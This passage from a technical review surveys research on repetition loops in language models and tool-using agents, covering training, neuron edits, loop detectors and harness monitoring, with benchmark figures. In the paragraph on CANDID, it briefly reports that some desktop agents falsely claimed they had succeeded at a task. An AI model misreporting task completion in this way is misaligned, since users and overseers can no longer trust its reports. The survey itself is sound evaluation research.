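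The main test used CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks when it could see its full history, and in 57.3% when the harness summarized any history longer than about 4,000 tokens. This is partly because a summary can lose the record of a past call. At 300 points in these runs, deleting the record of the latest call raised the chance that the agent would repeat that call from 3.3% to 48.8%. Gumaan also found that agents repeat more when the harness deletes a failed step.

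| Training of Qwen3-8B | Tasks with a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Imitating the chosen actions only | 37.7% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for each repeated call | 15.0% | 24.7% |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% |

The figure for reinforcement learning comes from a single evaluation run and the one for DeLoop from three, but the gap is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Larger models also solved more tasks after the training. Qwen3-14B went from 45.1% to 52.3%, and Qwen3-32B from 37.7% to 44.8%.

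Some of the reduction comes from shorter runs, which offer fewer chances to loop. DeLoop cut Qwen3-8B's average run from 15 steps to fewer than 5. Among runs of 11 to 20 steps, the loop rate fell from 69.1% to 29.2%, much less than it fell overall.

The agent also learned to stop more readily. At 250 points where it had looped before training, the trained agent repeated the call 6.0% of the time, down from 15.6%. It took the better action from the original run no more often than before, but it submitted a final answer in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%. Stopping earlier did little harm on CodeGym, where the trained agent solved 30.1% of the 164 tasks it answered within four steps on average, the same share that the untrained agent solved in 13 steps.

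Training with a higher learning rate cut the loop rate to 0.7%, but the agent gave up after 1.6 steps on average and solved only 19.3% of tasks. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, a version of DeLoop with more varied training data reduced the loop rate from 96.5% to 83.5%, but the share of tasks solved also fell, from 3.5% to 1.5%.

### Editing a few neurons

Another approach changes a few of the model's weights without any training. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* tested this on Gemma 4 models, which tend to loop when asked for long lists of facts. The researchers recorded a loop and estimated how much each neuron in a layer contributed to the probability of the loop's next token. They then altered the output weights of the neurons with the largest estimated contributions and tested which change reduced loops in complete answers.

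In the smallest model, E2B, the researchers edited one neuron in the tenth layer. They reversed the sign of its output weights, so that it subtracted whatever it had previously added to the vector. Loops fell from 13 to 0 in the 128 answers used to choose the edit. On 96 new answers, they fell only from 6 to 4, because the edit removed five loops and caused three others. The number of those answers that ended by themselves fell from 90 to 81. The paper takes its title from this single neuron, but these results are weak evidence for a general fix.

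Other edits worked better, and across four models the selected edits reduced loops on new prompts and random seeds from 46 to 12 in 384 answers. Most of the reduction came from E4B, where the researchers switched off three neurons, and the 31-billion-parameter model, where they switched off 1,062. The choice of neurons mattered in E4B, since five random edits of the same size all left more loops than the chosen edit did. In the 26-billion-parameter model, random edits did about as well as the chosen one. The ranking of neurons also changed greatly from one recorded loop to the next, which is evidence against a fixed set of "loop neurons".

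All these answers had a limit of 1,536 tokens. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, one kind of failure mostly replaced another in the two larger models. The table shows the outcomes of 48 answers in each condition.

| Outcome | 26B, original | 26B, edited | 31B, original | 31B, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated a phrase or list entry to the limit | 17 | 10 | 26 | 12 |
| Kept correcting itself to the limit | 17 | 29 | 6 | 26 |
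| Ended by itself | 14 | 9 | 16 | 10 |

The prompts asked for facts that the models had only partly learned, such as the title of every episode of *The Wire*. The edit made exact loops less likely but couldn't supply a missing title, so the model kept proposing titles and rejecting them. This fits the fallback account of repetition. The two smaller models finished at least 46 of 48 answers in every condition, perhaps because they give a wrong title without checking it.

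### What text detectors miss

The same study measured how often loop detectors make mistakes. People read 81 answers without seeing the detectors' results and judged 44 of them repetitive and 37 not.

| Detector | Repetitive answers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Antidoom | 18 of 44 | 1 of 37 |
| The Gemma researchers' own | 8 of 44 | 5 of 37 |

Antidoom's detector looks for exact copies, so it missed twelve lists whose entries differed only in their numbers, such as "48. Volans" and "49. Volans". The Gemma researchers' detector ignores list numbers, but it missed repeated blocks longer than 40 tokens and blocks whose wording varied. It also raised false alarms on useful repetition. In the longer tests, it flagged several complete lists of constellations because the model had checked the end of the alphabet and written "(none)" after W, X, Y and Z.

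The researchers chose the 81 answers to include many difficult cases, so the error rates in ordinary use would differ. The detectors' relative strictness also depends on the text. Of the original Qwen3.5-4B's 400 answers, Antidoom's detector flagged 181 and the other flagged 74.

Neither detector can reliably find a loop whose wording keeps changing. A model that writes "I must be hallucinating", then "Let me start over", then a new version of the same guess may never repeat a passage exactly. The warning system by Duan and colleagues monitors the model's internal vectors, so it can respond to repetition in meaning, but it raised many false alarms. A token limit stops a rephrased loop, but it can also cut off a long answer that is making progress.

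### Monitoring agents

Tool calls are easier to compare than prose because they have a fixed format. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, flags an agent as stuck when the same action has returned the same result four times in a row. By itself, this rule would miss an agent that alternates between two failing commands or changes one argument each time. It would also flag an agent that is waiting for a program to finish and keeps getting the result "still running".

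A looser rule would catch more loops but also flag more useful work. *DeLoop* also measured near-duplicate calls, such as calls to the same tool with slightly different arguments. With summarized histories, these made up 34.3% of Qwen3-8B's actions, compared with 24.8% for exact loops. But with the full history, near-duplicates were more common in the tasks the agent solved than in those it failed, so many were evidently a normal part of exploring a problem.

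Detecting a loop is only useful if the harness can respond to it. *DeLoop* tested several responses that required no training. When the harness refused each repeated call and returned the earlier result with a warning, the agent still attempted a repeat in 71.3% of tasks, about the same as the 69.8% without the block. Reminding the agent that it was stuck didn't reduce loops either. Ending the run when a loop was detected lowered the share of tasks solved from 25.1% to 21.7%, which suggests that some of the stopped runs would have recovered. This is indirect evidence of false alarms, from one evaluation of 300 tasks.

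*CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) combines a simple rule with a check by the model itself to catch loops in small models that operate a desktop computer from screenshots. The rule compares each proposed action with recent ones, treats clicks in nearly the same place as identical, and recognizes cycles of two to four actions. If the rule detects a pattern, the model uses the screen and the recent history to determine whether it is really stuck. If so, it generates four alternative actions, the software discards any that would continue the loop, and the model picks from the rest.

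On 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer use, CANDID raised the success rate of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 35.3% to 38.8% and increased running time by about 10%. Part of the gain comes from a second check, which lets the agent finish only if every action it samples marks the task as done. With only the loop check, some runs that would have failed by looping failed instead because the agent falsely claimed success.

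Lee and Choi also tried telling the agent that it was looping, but it repeated exactly the same action 61.5% of the time. Gumaan's instruction not to repeat failed calls had a similarly weak effect, so a choice between concrete alternatives seems to help small models more than advice does.

The loop check activated in 26.6% of steps, and the agent kept its original action in 42.9% of those. Not all of these cases were necessarily false alarms, because the agent also keeps its action when no usable alternative remains. Lee and Choi acknowledge that the rule may miss longer or irregular cycles. Another weakness is that the confirmation step relies on the judgment of the same model that may be stuck.

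Developers can test a model for divergence before they release it. garak, NVIDIA's open-source vulnerability scanner for language models, has a probe that asks a model to repeat a word and checks whether the answer turns into other text. Divergence rarely leaks anything, so a positive result is weak evidence of a leak, and a negative result doesn't rule out memorized text. Finding a leak requires comparing the output with the training data.

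### Which measure covers which failure

| Failure | Available measures | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data leaks | Deduplication, filters on prompts | Near-copies remain, and filters leave the memorized text in the model |
| A model stops repeating a word | Sink-neuron patch, garak's probe | Nobody has measured how often the patch prevents divergence |
| A reasoning model starts to loop | FTPO, edits to neurons | Rephrased loops and missing knowledge |
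| A loop continues | Growing penalties, LoopGuard | Rephrased loops, and damage to text that has to repeat |
| Many examples change behavior | Training on long series of examples, a refusal at the end of the prompt | Tests of the training cover one small model |
| A repeated claim changes an answer | None of the measures described here | The whole problem |
| An agent repeats a failed action | DeLoop, CANDID, bans on exact repeats | Varied failures, and agents that have no better action |

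Most of the measures act on exact repetition, which is easy to define and count. None of them gives a model the fact or the next step it lacks.

### When repetition is useful

Suppressing repetition does the most harm in text that has to reuse the same words. The Gemma researchers asked E4B 30 times for a long Rust program. With a repetition penalty of 1.15, every program was sound. At 1.30, 22 of the 30 ran to the token limit, and at least 20 of those contained broken code. After using the standard command `writeln!`, the model avoided repeating it and wrote `writable!`, which doesn't exist. The 31-billion-parameter model didn't have these problems at 1.30.

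Editing neurons avoids this problem but can remove other useful repetition. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the original 31-billion-parameter model completed the list of 88 constellations in 5 of 8 attempts, each time finishing with a repetitive check of the last letters of the alphabet. The edited model did so in only 1 of 8. In the other 7, it no longer made the check and kept correcting itself.

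FTPO changes the model's preferences only at points where a loop began, so it should interfere less with ordinary copying. The version of Qwen3.5-4B whose training was stopped early kept its accuracy on all seven benchmarks. Tasks that require exact copying, which Chen and Wang used to test penalties, would measure the effect on copying more directly.

The drawback of this training for agents is that they check less often. After DeLoop, repeated calls that returned nothing new fell from 24.9% to 2.5% of Qwen3-8B's steps, but repeated calls that did return something new also fell, from 10.6% to 5.8%. At 80 points where another attempt was reasonable because the same call had earlier returned a different result, the untrained agent tried again 51.7% of the time and the trained one 36.1%. This did not reduce overall performance on CodeGym, but an agent that has to wait for a slow program or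 a person's reply needs to keep checking.
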